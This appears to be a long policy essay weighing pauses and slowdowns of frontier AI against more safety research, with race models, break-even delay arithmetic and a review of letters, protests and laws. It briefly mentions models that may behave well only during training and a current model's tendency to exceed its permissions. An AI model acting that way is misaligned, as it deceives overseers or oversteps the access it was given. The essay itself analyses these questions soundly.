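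Belrose's confidence that developers can correct faults rests partly on what she calls the white box argument. Developers can read and adjust every connection in an AI system, which nobody can do with a child's brain. The standard training algorithm calculates how to change each connection to improve the system's behaviour, so she expects it to remove a secret murderous plan that doesn't improve the system's score. A commenter replied that nobody can yet distinguish a model that has learned to behave well everywhere from one that has learned to do so only in training.

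Parts of this case are weaker now. Researchers would have plenty to study during a pause today, because current models have known faults that nobody has fixed, such as GPT-6.1 Astra's tendency to exceed its permissions. Belrose also assumed that progress would be gradual unless a pause disturbed it. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports an estimate by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's researchers believe that AI's own help explains much of the increase. If AI systems that build better AI could cause a sudden jump even without a pause, an overhang is a weaker reason to reject a pause, because the jump after a pause would at least follow more safety research.

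The size of the overhang is also uncertain. By 2023, demand from gamers and other customers had driven much of the progress in chips. As AI companies buy a larger share, a long ban on training would remove more of the reason to develop better ones. Supporters of a pause add that one ending in an explosion of capabilities would have failed, because a successful pause would last until people knew how to continue safely. That describes the goal fairly, but Belrose argued that real governments probably wouldn't achieve it.

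### Rivals who keep going

Grace credits the blogger Scott Alexander with a common version of the rivals argument, which is that campaigners worried about AI safety would mostly slow the friendliest and most careful American companies, so more reckless developers would build advanced AI first. Shah gave an example of how this could happen by accident. The public might demand limits on computing power for companies that say they are building artificial general intelligence. Those limits would apply to the companies that have safety teams, but not to the ones that dismiss the idea of general intelligence and say they only build powerful tools.

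Belrose predicted that during a pause limited to Western countries, secret laboratories would train models on rented computers abroad, and the least careful researchers would take remote jobs with foreign companies. Governments outside the pause would invest heavily to get ahead, and those inside would be tempted to attack foreign data centres before it was too late. She acknowledged that some of these predictions were probably wrong.

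A leading US AI company that stopped alone for a year would probably lose its lead over both American and Chinese rivals. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's November estimate that the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A six-week delay would therefore use up 12% to 23% of the lead over China, but about half of a three-month lead over another American company.

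Amodei's figures are one person's estimate, and he has a stake in them because close rivals are his main justification for not stopping. The American lead over China may also be growing. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post believes that Chinese developers have started to fall behind because Anthropic and OpenAI have made distillation (training one model on another's answers) much harder. And if Kokotajlo is right that an American slowdown would also slow Chinese companies, they would take longer to catch up than the size of the lead suggests.

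A lead of a few months can also become more valuable over time. According to *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, a company that starts a year behind stays about a year behind while progress is steady. But once AI systems begin to improve themselves, the first company to reach that point could soon be many years ahead by today's standards. A delay of a few weeks might therefore matter little now but decide the race later. This makes the argument about rivals strongest against late delays, the kind that supporters of buying time value most.

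The same commenter explained with rough numbers why stopping alone can be a bad bet. Suppose there is an 80% chance that things go well if your company builds advanced AI quickly, but only a 60% chance if a rival does. By stopping, you give up 20 percentage points. Now suppose there is some chance, q, that your example persuades everyone else to stop, and that the chance of a good outcome would then be 90% (this figure is invented). Stopping is better only if

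0.9q + 0.6(1 − q) > 0.8

which means that q has to be above two thirds. Few people would be that confident. With a smaller difference between the companies, say 80% and 75%, q would only have to exceed one third.

Nearly every developer thinks it is more careful than its rivals, so these judgements deserve suspicion. thezvi also objects that when a careful company races, it induces others to race. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, accepts that being ahead accelerates the field, but argues that a leading company can also pull others towards better safety practices, for example because job candidates tell the companies they turn down why they preferred Anthropic. Whether racing carefully makes the world safer depends on which effect is larger, and he doesn't estimate either.

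### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how competition could affect safety when n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. The larger μ is, the more the race depends on capability rather than on skipping precautions.

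Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, the point at which no team can do better by changing only its own safety level.

A team that lowers s slightly is more likely to win, but its AI is also more dangerous in the cases where it would have won anyway. If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, these effects balance at

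s = μ / (e × n)

and the teams take full precautions if μ is at least e × n. Each extra rival makes a team less likely to win anyway, so it has less to lose by cutting corners. The formulas are longer when teams know more. The table applies them to a race with μ = 3.

| What each team knows | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
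| Only its own | 15% | 50% | 8% | 17% |
| Everyone's | 30% | 54% | 16% | 33% |

*Chance of disaster*

Throughout the table, more rivals and more enmity either raise the risk or leave it at zero. Knowledge of teams' capabilities raises it too, which surprised Armstrong and colleagues. A leader who can see another team close behind cuts corners to stay ahead, while a team that knows no one's capability has no particular reason to. But when there is little enmity and the race depends mostly on cutting corners, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's capability than only their own.

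Adding rivals can also make disaster less likely. When each team knows only its own capability, only weak teams take big risks, and with more teams the winner is less likely to be weak. If μ is 6 and e is 0.5, for example, the chance of disaster is about 2% with two teams and 0.5% with five.

This model, which people sometimes cite for the rivals argument, supports it only partly. If no team knows anyone's capability, and one takes extra precautions while the others carry on as before, disaster becomes slightly less likely, though the careful team wins less often. A team that drops out usually reduces the risk too, because fewer rivals remain. Slowing down backfires only if the other teams are more reckless to begin with, but Armstrong and colleagues assumed that all teams choose in the same way. The rivals argument therefore depends more on how much the companies differ in recklessness than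 on whether they are racing.

Armstrong and colleagues also favour cooperation. Teams could merge, share discoveries or agree on common aims, and with enough trust they could agree to take more precautions than they would in equilibrium. The finding that knowing about rivals' progress can increase the danger is more awkward for supporters of pacing, whose plans rely on inspectors and on companies revealing what they are doing. But the model has no stage at which teams make an agreement and check that the others keep it. Armstrong and colleagues warn that secrecy can make it harder to build trust, so teams might need to know what their rivals are doing to end a race, even if that knowledge is dangerous while the race is open.

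### What people lose by waiting

Even a pause that everyone obeyed would have a downside. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If advanced AI could cure most diseases, delaying it by several years would mean that many more families lose someone shortly before a cure arrives.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2003 paper "Astronomical Waste" considers how many people could live if civilisation spread through space, and how many of those lives are lost for each year that this is delayed. The number is enormous, but a flourishing civilisation could last for billions of years, so a decade's delay would remove only a tiny fraction of the possible future, while extinction would remove all of it. Bostrom concluded that lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10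 million years, which is one per cent of a billion years. For anyone who counts possible future people equally, safety therefore matters far more than speed.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, asks instead what would be best for people who are already alive. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone now living will die within decades unless medicine changes drastically. In his simplest model, people have 40 more years to live on average without superintelligence. With it, they could keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old and live for about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that it kills everyone immediately, building it raises life expectancy when

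(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below about 97%. If superintelligence extended the average remaining life to only 60 years, the limit would be 33%.

The 97% figure is not a recommendation, because this model compares only building superintelligence now with never building it. The model also counts a gamble for 1,400 years of life as worth taking no matter how much a person values the life they already have. Bostrom's later models let people wait while safety improves, and some of them include risk aversion.

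A rough calculation shows when waiting stops helping. If people have 40 years left on average, about 2.5% die each year. Suppose the risk of disaster at launch is 50% and safety research cuts it by a tenth each year. Waiting for the first year lowers the risk by five percentage points, but 2.5% of people die that year and lose an even chance of a much longer life, a loss of only 1.25 points. After almost nine years the risk has fallen to 20%, and another year would gain two points and lose two, so waiting longer no longer helps. This calculation leaves out the value of the years people live while they wait. In his own version, Bostrom finds that the best delay is usually under ten years, unless the initial risk is very high and safety research is slow. When the initial risk is low, it is usually best not to wait.

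Bostrom also distinguishes between the years before anyone can build artificial general intelligence and the time between building it and deploying it widely. He assumes that safety research speeds up greatly in the second period, because researchers can study the real system, and then slows down as they solve the easier problems. The best plan in many of his scenarios is therefore to reach the second period quickly and then pause for some months or a few years. In another version, developers test the system repeatedly, launch it soon if it keeps passing, and wait longer if it fails. He warns that a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good.

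His paper is mainly a case against early delay, and that conclusion depends on his assumption about when safety research is fastest. It also supports late delay and threshold-based pacing, even though it reads like a case against slowing AI.

### Why the two papers can disagree

If a ten-year delay would cut the chance of extinction from 20% to 15%, it would be bad for people now alive but good for humanity as a whole. Someone alive today has an 80% chance of surviving the arrival of superintelligence if it comes now. With the delay, they have about a 78% chance of living through the ten years, in Bostrom's simplest model, and then an 85% chance of surviving the arrival, which gives about 66% overall. Humanity's chance of survival rises from 80% to 85%, and the ten lost years hardly matter.

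Bostrom doesn't claim the second paper replaces the first. In a preface to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on LessWrong, he says he planned to include the perspective of future generations but left it out because of length. A reply under the post, apparently his, says he wouldn't endorse the focus on existing people all things considered, but that it could be one part of a more plausible view.

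Critics worry that readers will ignore such qualifications. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom calls arguments for accelerating AI abhorrent in present circumstances, including Bostrom's paper. Haggstrom is 58, so a cure for ageing would presumably be worth a lot to him, but he worries that AI will kill him before he is 65. The danger is greater if the people who control AI base their decisions on their own survival. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* finds that a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, but that it would be rational for selfish decision-makers to accept more.

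Medical progress might also reduce the harm from waiting. In Bostrom's model, if people became confident that medicine would slow age-related decline by 90% within five years, it might make sense to wait 50 years for superintelligence, since most people could expect to survive until then. Less powerful AI might help develop such medicine, and several pause proposals would let people keep using existing systems. However, Bostrom doubts that medical AI would reduce death rates quickly, because new treatments need long trials and then have to reach billions of people.

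### What this means for careers

The overhang argument matters more for choosing which policy to work on than for deciding whether to work on policy at all. A campaigner who wins a long ban on training, with no limit on chips and no plan for lifting the ban, could leave the world facing a larger jump in AI capabilities when it ends. Compute policy and designing the rules for resuming development therefore look more useful. The argument barely counts against the work of an evaluator who holds a model back for two months because it failed a test.

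Competition from rivals is a strong reason not to spend a career persuading one careful company to stop alone, and a weaker reason to avoid work on a national law. It is a much weaker objection to work on international agreements, which are meant to bind the rivals too. Ord thinks the United States and China could eventually agree not to build superintelligence, because the danger will be easier to see as systems improve. Competition also makes information security more valuable, since a thief who copied a leading model could erase a lead of 6 to 12 months in a day. Diario TI reports that Amodei wants to limit both China's supply of chips and its remote access to data centres.

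Belrose opposes even a worldwide pause because she fears that a body powerful enough to enforce one could become a permanent tyranny. Supporters of a pause reply that controls on nuclear material haven't led to tyranny, and that large data centres are currently no harder to control. That may change as chips get cheaper and smaller, so people working on treaties should favour ways of checking compliance that need as little surveillance as possible.

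An agreement to slow AI would still delay its benefits. People who give future generations equal weight can mostly disregard that delay when they choose a job. Those who care mainly about people now alive have a reason to avoid early delay, but under Bostrom's model they still have a reason to work on safety tests and on making a short, late pause possible. Shah's reason for staying out of efforts to stop AI was that his limited time seemed better spent on alignment techniques. He added that this was specific to him, and someone with a talent for negotiating treaties could reasonably conclude the opposite.

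## How much a delay is worth compared with more research

If 1,000 people work on AI safety, delaying dangerous AI by a year gives them 1,000 more years of work in total. One person who spends an entire career on safety research adds perhaps 40. By this comparison, slowing AI looks far better than research, but another calculation from 2022 makes it look 100 times worse. The two calculations differ in only one assumption.

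### The break-even delay

A researcher-year is the work that an average safety researcher does in one year. If there are N safety researchers, a delay of d years adds N × d researcher-years. One more researcher who works for T years adds q × T, where q is that person's productivity compared with the average. The two contributions are equal when

d = qT / N

The break-even delay is the delay to dangerous AI that would add as many researcher-years as joining safety research. Someone who expects to cause a longer delay adds more researcher-years by slowing AI. To illustrate with round numbers, if the field has 1,000 researchers and the person would work in it for five years at average productivity, the break-even delay is 0.005 years, or about 1.8 days. With the roughly 600 technical researchers in the 2025 count, it would be about three days. Only the expected delay matters, so a 1% chance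 of causing a six-month delay also counts as about 1.8 days.

Even a delay of 1.8 days could matter. Suppose researchers will find some crucial safety method during the next ten years, and every day is equally likely. If dangerous AI arrives 1.8 days later, the chance that they find the method in time rises by about 0.05 percentage points. That is a tiny increase, but adding one average researcher to a field of 1,000 would achieve about the same, by bringing the discovery forward 1.8 days over five years.

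The result depends heavily on q, because some researchers are far more productive than others. Larsen and colleagues found it plausible that the best alignment researchers are worth more than 50 to 100 median ones. Suppose 10 people in a field of 1,000 each do 100 times as much as any of the other 990. The field then does the work of 1,990 ordinary researchers. An ordinary researcher breaks even by causing a 22-hour delay, but one of the best ten would have to cause a three-month delay. This is why the 2022 essay told promising researchers to stay where they were. The essay also conceded that it is extremely hard to tell which of the top tenth of junior researchers will be exceptional. In this example, someone in the top tenth has a one-in-ten chance of being among the best ten, and so breaks even at about ten days of delay.

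A target of a few days of delay per person adds up to a long delay across many advocates. If 120 advocates each work for five years, they give up 600 researcher-years, which is a year's work for a field of 600 researchers. Together they would have to delay dangerous AI by a year to do as much good as they could have done as average researchers.

Larsen and colleagues wanted a larger shift, from about 80% of alignment researchers working directly on the problem to 50%, which would have to produce an even longer delay. If dangerous systems are five years away, the smaller group would need eight years to do the same amount of research, so the shift would have to delay those systems by three years. If the people who switched had been doing only a tenth of the useful research, a delay of just under seven months would be enough. The essay's recommendation therefore relies on the switch being made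 by people who contribute relatively little to the research.

### The headcount objection

A commenter named Linch reached the opposite conclusion in November 2022. The comment was on *Instead of technical research, more people should focus on buying time* (2022), the copy of the essay that Larsen's co-author Akash Wasil posted on the Effective Altruism Forum. Linch had heard that there were about 300 alignment researchers, and guessed that 30,000 people were trying to advance AI capabilities. One more researcher increases alignment research by 1/300. If one person working to slow AI cancels out one capabilities worker, AI slows by 1/30,000. By these numbers, research is 100 times more useful, so Linch concluded that people should try to slow AI only if they are 100 times better at it.

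Another commenter, Emrik, replied that the number of capabilities workers cancels out of the comparison. An average researcher among 300 does about 0.3% of the field's work, so someone who works on delaying AI instead can match that contribution if each hour of their work delays AI by 12 seconds.

Both calculations are correct. To see why, let C be the number of capabilities workers, and let L be a person's leverage, the number of capabilities workers whose output that person offsets. If AI progress is proportional to C, someone who works for T years causes a delay of

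d = L × T / C

This equals the break-even delay when L = qC/N, which is 100 with Linch's numbers and q = 1. At a leverage of 1, five years of work delays AI by about an hour and a half, and 300 researchers can do 0.05 researcher-years of work in that time. At a leverage of 100, the delay is six days, which matches the break-even formula for a field of 300 and gives them time for five researcher-years of work. Linch assumed a leverage of 1, while Emrik asked how long a delay would be enough and left open whether anyone could cause it.

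The table repeats the calculation with more recent numbers. Its range of 1,000 to 10,000 capabilities workers at the four leading companies is rough, so these results are also illustrative.

| Headcounts | Safety researchers | Capabilities workers | Delay from five years' work at a leverage of 1 | Break-even leverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linch's figures | 300 | 30,000 | 1.5 hours | 100 |
| Four companies, low estimate | 600 | 1,000 | 1.8 days | 1.7 |
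| Four companies, high estimate | 600 | 10,000 | 4.4 hours | 17 |
| Linch's capabilities figure with today's safety field | 600 | 30,000 | 1.5 hours | 50 |

The safety field has about doubled, which halves the break-even leverage. The rest of the drop comes from counting only four companies. That narrower count makes sense for a rule that binds those companies, but only if others couldn't quickly take over their work.

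Leverage depends on what people do. If a campaigner persuades an engineer to resign, the company will probably hire another, so the leverage may be well below 1. A rule can have much more leverage because it affects everyone at once. Suppose 20 people spend two years getting a testing requirement passed, and it delays the frontier by one month. If there are 10,000 capabilities workers, 40 years of campaigning cancels out about 830 years of their work. That is a leverage of about 21, slightly above the break-even figure of 17.

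Linch doubted that slowing AI would get easier as the industry grew, because more researchers and more people whose livelihoods depend on AI would have a stake in continuing. If safety researchers produced a method as cheap and easy to install as free software, Linch expected all the major companies to use it and perhaps thank the researchers. Emrik answered that a bigger industry also contains more people to persuade and makes good regulation more valuable. Linch's point seems right for persuading people one at a time. For legislation, a bigger industry increases both the effect of a successful rule and the opposition to it, so the headcount ratio is little help in deciding which career is better.

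A third commenter suggested that only about 30 alignment researchers and 3,000 capabilities researchers were pushing the frontier. There would still be 100 capabilities researchers for each alignment researcher, but the other 270 alignment researchers would then give up very little by trying to influence the 3,000.

In a footnote to their essay, Larsen and colleagues give their own estimate that an hour spent buying time yields 1.5 to 5 hours of research. They described it as a rough calculation with several conservative assumptions. For example, it ignored their expectation that impact is more unequal in alignment research than in buying time. They said they were revising the estimate and hoped to publish the new version. The footnote gives none of the inputs, but under the formulas above and Linch's headcounts, the estimate implies that each person who buys time would have to offset 150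 to 500 capabilities workers, which amounts to delaying AI by 18 to 60 seconds for every hour of work.

The estimate counts "quality-adjusted" research hours, so some of them may be worth more than an ordinary hour. If AI assistants made the hours gained from the delay worth five times as much, a leverage of 30 to 100 would be enough. Emrik had called the essay's point about extra time for everyone perhaps the most important thing he had read on the forum. He later became much less optimistic about buying time, though he still thought it a high priority to investigate.

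### When delay also adds risk

So far, the comparison hasn't required any estimate of how much safety research reduces risk, because both strategies produce the same thing, researcher-years. That changes if delay has side effects, such as an overhang or a lead for less careful rivals. Suppose the research done in an extra year cuts the risk of catastrophe by r percentage points, while the side effects of the delay add h points. The break-even delay becomes

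d = (qT / N) × r / (r − h)

If r is 1.44 and h is 0.5, the 1.8 days from the first example rise to about 2.8 days. They rise to six days if h is 1, and to more than two months if h is 1.4. If h exceeds 1.44, slowing AI does harm, and a longer delay does more harm. These numbers are invented, but they show that side effects don't change the comparison much until they are nearly as large as the benefit. Someone with high expected leverage should therefore worry more about whether a delay helps at all than about whether it lasts two days or three.

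Dangers other than AI can also increase h. In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, McAleese (2022) argues that superintelligent AI could reduce most other threats to humanity, including synthetic biology and nanotechnology, so delaying it leaves people exposed to those threats for longer. He concludes that delay tends to lower total risk if AI risk is high compared with all other risks combined, and to raise it otherwise. If those other threats added 0.1 points a year, the break-even delay in the example would still be about two days, but at 2 points a year, slowing AI would do harm.

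The same arithmetic applies to spillover. In a field of 1,000, an average researcher whose five years of work bring dangerous AI forward by more than 1.8 days takes more research time from the field than they add. The guesses about reinforcement learning from human feedback put the speed-up from safety researchers at less than four weeks. With a four-week speed-up, a field of 300 loses about 23 researcher-years. The method may well have been worth more than that to safety, but an ordinary project with the same spillover probably would not be.

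### What researcher-years leave out

The formula treats the 1,001st researcher as being as useful as the average one. But newcomers may duplicate other people's work or need help from busy managers. Suppose a field with four times as many people gets only twice as much done. One more researcher then adds half as much as the average researcher, and the break-even delay falls from 1.8 days to 22 hours. A delay avoids this problem because it gives existing researchers more time without adding newcomers.

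Returns can also diminish as researchers solve the easier problems and move on to harder ones. This reduces the value of both an extra researcher and extra time, so it doesn't favour either strategy at first. But it makes very long delays less worthwhile if the side effects stay the same each year. For example, if the benefit of research starts at 1.44 points a year and falls by a fifth each year, while side effects add a constant 0.5 points a year, the sixth year of delay does more harm than good.

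In the formula, 1,000 people working for one day count the same as one person working for nearly three years. That can't be right for every project, because some work has to happen in sequence. If an experiment takes six months and the next one depends on its results, hiring more people won't produce the second result much sooner. A delay gives researchers time to run both.

The value of a delay also depends on how many people are in the field when the extra time arrives. If the field grows from 1,000 to 3,000 people before dangerous systems are close, delaying those systems gives 3,000 people more time, and the break-even delay is 15 hours. If late research is also worth five times as much, the break-even falls to about three hours.

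Research can also produce ideas that make other researchers more productive, as Emrik noted in the discussion of the essay. These ideas may spread slowly until enough researchers vouch for them, so it helps to have them early. If somebody finds a method that makes 1,000 researchers 1% more productive for five years, the method is worth 50 researcher-years, and the break-even delay rises to 18 days.

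AI systems that do safety research make headcounts a poor measure of research effort. At the prices in the August 2026 experiment, five agents running all year would cost about $175,000 in model fees. If agents did as much work as 9,400 average researchers, alongside 600 people, adding one more person would be worth about as much as a four-hour delay. That estimate would exaggerate the case for delay if the agents worked only on failures that people already know how to measure. A person who found a way to measure something new might direct thousands of agents, and would then have a very high q.

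Companies can also put agents to work on capabilities, so the number of people doing capabilities research matters less too. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, counts computing power instead. In his scenario, a company initially uses 50% of its computing power for capabilities research, 5% for safety research and the rest for customers. If research speed were proportional to computing power, the ratio of 50 to 5 would replace C/N, and the break-even leverage would be 10. But Gan assumes diminishing returns in both kinds of research, so this is only a rough comparison.

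### Growth against extinction risk

Economists have modeled how fast to develop AI, though most of their models were not designed to compare careers. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) considers a society that chooses how many years to use AI before stopping. Each year of use makes its economy grow by 10% but carries the same risk of extinction. For simplicity, the model assumes that all the growth and all the risk arrive at once.

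Using the AI for longer is worthwhile as long as

g / δ > v

where g is the growth rate, δ is the annual risk of extinction and v is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. Jones puts v at about 6 in the United States today, because people there value a year of life at around $250,000 and consume about $40,000. With a risk of 1% a year, g/δ is 10, so the society should continue until it is rich enough for v to reach 10. With a risk of 2%, g/δ is 5, which is already less than 6, so it should stop immediately.

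The time v takes to reach 10 depends on how quickly extra consumption becomes less valuable to people as they get richer. Economists describe this with γ, which also measures aversion to risk. The table gives Jones's results for a risk of 1% a year.

| γ | Years of use | Consumption afterwards | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times today's | 4% |
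| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times today's | 2% |

Jones says he made up the annual risks. He also finds that people should accept much more danger if AI helps them live longer, because longer lives don't lose value as people get richer the way extra consumption does. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reaches a similar result about risk aversion, finding that with a realistic level of it, society would avoid transformative AI in nearly all scenarios unless the AI was almost completely safe.

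In Jones's simple model, halving the annual risk from 2% to 1% changes the best choice from not using AI at all to using it for years. This suggests how valuable it could be to make AI safer by waiting, though the model doesn't include that option. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, added a six-month pause that reduces the annual risk from 1% to either 0.95% or 0.9%. The economy grows by 2% a year during the pause and by 30% while people use the AI.

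In most of Houlden's cases, the pause does more harm than good because it postpones the growth. It helps only if γ is low and either people give the future a lot of weight or the pause brings the larger reduction in risk. At best, it raises the value of the future by 3.27%, while the losses in other cases are around 0.4%. Houlden also calculated the ideal length of a pause, but added a correction in August 2025 because a coding error had made some of those results wrong.

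These models take the risk reduction from waiting as given or leave it out, so they can't show whether safety research will achieve that reduction. They are more useful for judging what we would lose by delaying.

### How long to wait, and when

Bostrom calculates how long people now alive should wait before launching superintelligence, depending on the speed of safety progress. The table shows the results from his basic model, which doesn't discount the future. Safety progress is the share of the remaining risk that researchers eliminate each year.

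| Risk if launched now | 1% progress a year | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | No wait | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | No wait | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 80% | 14.3 years | 13.8 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |

The longest delays are justified when safety research is slow but still fast enough to be worth waiting for. When progress is very fast, the risk soon becomes low enough to launch, while very slow progress often achieves too little to make up for the people who die in the meantime.

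Gan's model is closer to the choice between delay and more research. It covers the period from AI that can fully automate software engineering to AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually everything. Following the AI Futures Project's judgements, he assumes that at full speed this takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. Each month of delay allows more safety research, but the existing AI remains dangerous while researchers work. The value of a month is therefore

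value = m × A − w

Here A is the danger still ahead, m is the rate at which a month's safety research reduces it, and w is the danger of operating the current model for that month. Gan measures danger as a total hazard, H, where the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H), so a 75% probability is a hazard of 1.386. At the start of the period, a month's delay is worth 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002, or about 0.117. One month therefore lowers the chance of catastrophe by roughly three percentage points, far more than the 1.44 points a year in the earlier invented example.

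In Gan's model, a 12-month pause at the start cuts the risk from 75% to 40% if the company does its usual amount of safety research. If it also moves the computing power it uses for capabilities work to safety, the risk falls to 15%. The 40% is an assumption, because Gan chose the productivity of safety research to match the AI Futures Project's judgement about what government-enforced limits on risk could achieve. The results therefore support slowing AI less strongly than they appear to. If research were a tenth as productive and the risk at full speed were still 75%, his formula would give a risk of 72% after the pause.

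In the scenario, half of all safety learning needs no dedicated computing power, for example because the company learns from models already in use. The other half grows with the square root of safety's share. Raising that share from 5% to 10% therefore speeds up learning by only 21%, which over 18 months adds about as much knowledge as a delay of 3.7 months. Under the simple researcher-year formula, doubling safety research for 18 months would be worth a delay of 18 months. If Gan's assumptions about diminishing returns are roughly right, the simple formula undervalues delay by a factor of nearly five.

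Delay is worth most at the beginning of Gan's 18 months. A month's pause at the usual level of safety research becomes harmful after about month 16, because the current model is already dangerous by then and little of the danger is still to come. This is consistent with Larsen and colleagues, since even the first month of this period is late by their standards. Waiting longer can reduce the risk further if stronger models make safety research more productive and earlier knowledge goes out of date. When Gan assumes that productivity triples and half the knowledge fades, the best time to start a 12-month pause is just after month 9, but starting then instead of immediately only lowers the risk from 30% to 27%.

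He also works out how productive safety research must be for a one-year delay to be enough. Operating the final model without any safety knowledge would be about 57 times more dangerous per month than the limit he sets, so researchers would have to halve the danger nearly six times. At the productivity Gan assumes, each halving takes 2.9 months with all the company's computing power, so they need at least 17 months. The delay extends development from 18 months at full speed to 30. If research is less than 57% as productive as he assumes, no schedule can keep the danger below the limit within that time. Gan notes that nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the danger.

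## What efforts to slow AI have achieved

A bill meant to slow AI can become law without delaying dangerous systems. The test for any such effort is whether it changed the pace of frontier development. The answer always depends partly on judgement, because nobody can observe how fast development would have gone without the effort.

A delay at a single company is especially easy to misread, because its rivals carry on. If the leading company loses D weeks and its nearest rival is L weeks behind, then

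frontier delay = the smaller of D and L

A six-week delay by the leading company sets the frontier back six weeks if that company was three months ahead of its nearest rival, but only two weeks if it was two weeks ahead. If a company that isn't in the lead stops, the frontier may not move back at all.

A company that holds back a model's release but not its training may not slow AI development, because it can use the finished model internally to build the next one.

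### Letters, statements and protests

In March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on extreme risks from technology, published an open letter. The signers wanted all AI companies to pause the training of models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and governments to step in if the companies refused. More than 30,000 people signed, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk. No leading company announced a pause, no government ordered one, and Musk launched his own AI company, xAI, that July.

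After the letter, about a year passed before any company released a model clearly better than GPT-4, but a gap that long was likely even without the letter. OpenAI had taken almost three years to get from GPT-3 to GPT-4, and its rivals were still catching up.

The letter may have done more to change what people were willing to say in public. Two months later Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, though they didn't promise to slow down.

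In October 2025 the institute went further and called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and the public strongly supports it. The signers included Bengio and fellow AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, as well as Steve Bannon and Prince Harry. No government has adopted the ban, though Senator Sanders announced a bill with a similar aim less than a year later.

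PauseAI's protests have probably recruited volunteers and attracted reporters, but there is no public sign that any of them has changed a company's training schedule.

Public opinion could still make a difference, although it isn't yet clear what the public wants. 80,000 Hours cites a *Washington Post* poll in which 51% of voters trusted neither party to handle AI, while 19% trusted the Democrats and 18% the Republicans. In a poll by *The Argument*, 39% of voters had a positive view of AI's impact on society and 33% had a negative one. These results suggest that many voters haven't settled on a position, which gives campaigners an opportunity. But neither question was about the speed of AI development, so politicians who want to slow AI can't cite these figures as a mandate.

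### Disclosure laws and laws that could slow AI

California is the best-documented case of advocates getting an AI safety law passed. Senator Scott Wiener introduced his first bill, SB-1047, in February 2024. It would have required safety tests before release and made developers liable for certain harms. Two advocacy groups, Encode AI and the Secure AI Project, helped get it through the legislature despite fierce industry opposition. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 and set up a panel to recommend a different approach.

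The panel suggested transparency and protection for whistleblowers, which gave Wiener a template for SB-53. He and the groups sponsoring the bill had a placeholder ready by January 2025. To keep the bill advancing, they limited it to the largest companies and dropped a requirement for outside audits. According to 80,000 Hours, the governor's office was mostly uninvolved until August and then brokered the final terms. Newsom signed the bill in September 2025.

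The advocates succeeded on their second attempt, with SB-53, after giving up the provisions most likely to delay or block a model. The law doesn't require a company to pass any test before it trains or releases a model. It probably has almost no direct effect on the pace of AI, and its supporters mostly didn't claim otherwise.

It's harder to say what SB-1047, the vetoed bill, would have done. thezvi observes that the major companies already test their models before release, so a legal duty to test would have slowed them only if failing a test had serious consequences. Although the bill failed, 80,000 Hours says much of the coalition and policy work behind it carried over to SB-53 and made that bill's quick passage possible. It also acknowledges that advocates can rarely be sure they caused a success, because several groups usually work on the same issue and all claim some credit.

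New York's RAISE Act has similar requirements to SB-53, and the Secure AI Project played a leading role there too. The European Union's AI Act goes further, requiring developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce severe risks and allowing regulators to restrict a model's sale in the EU. The EU has postponed the Act's duties for "high-risk" uses, such as software that screens job applicants. The delay matters to the people affected by those systems, but it probably has little effect on how fast companies build frontier models.

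| Law | Status | Main duties for frontier companies | Could it hold a model back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB-1047 (California) | Vetoed in 2024 | Test models before release, accept liability for some harms | Yes |
| SB-53 (California) | Signed in September 2025 | Publish safety protocols, report catastrophic incidents, protect whistleblowers | Not directly |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Takes effect in January 2027 | Similar to SB-53 | Not directly |
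| AI Act (European Union) | In force since 2024, with some duties postponed | Assess and reduce severe risks, report serious incidents | It could keep a model off the EU market |

A disclosure law might slow AI later. If companies have to report incidents, legislators will have better evidence for a stricter law, and employees can compare what their company does with what it published. But thezvi reports that Anthropic wrote a compliance framework for SB-53 that is separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. If companies treat the compliance framework as paperwork and use a different document to make decisions, outsiders will learn less from the framework.

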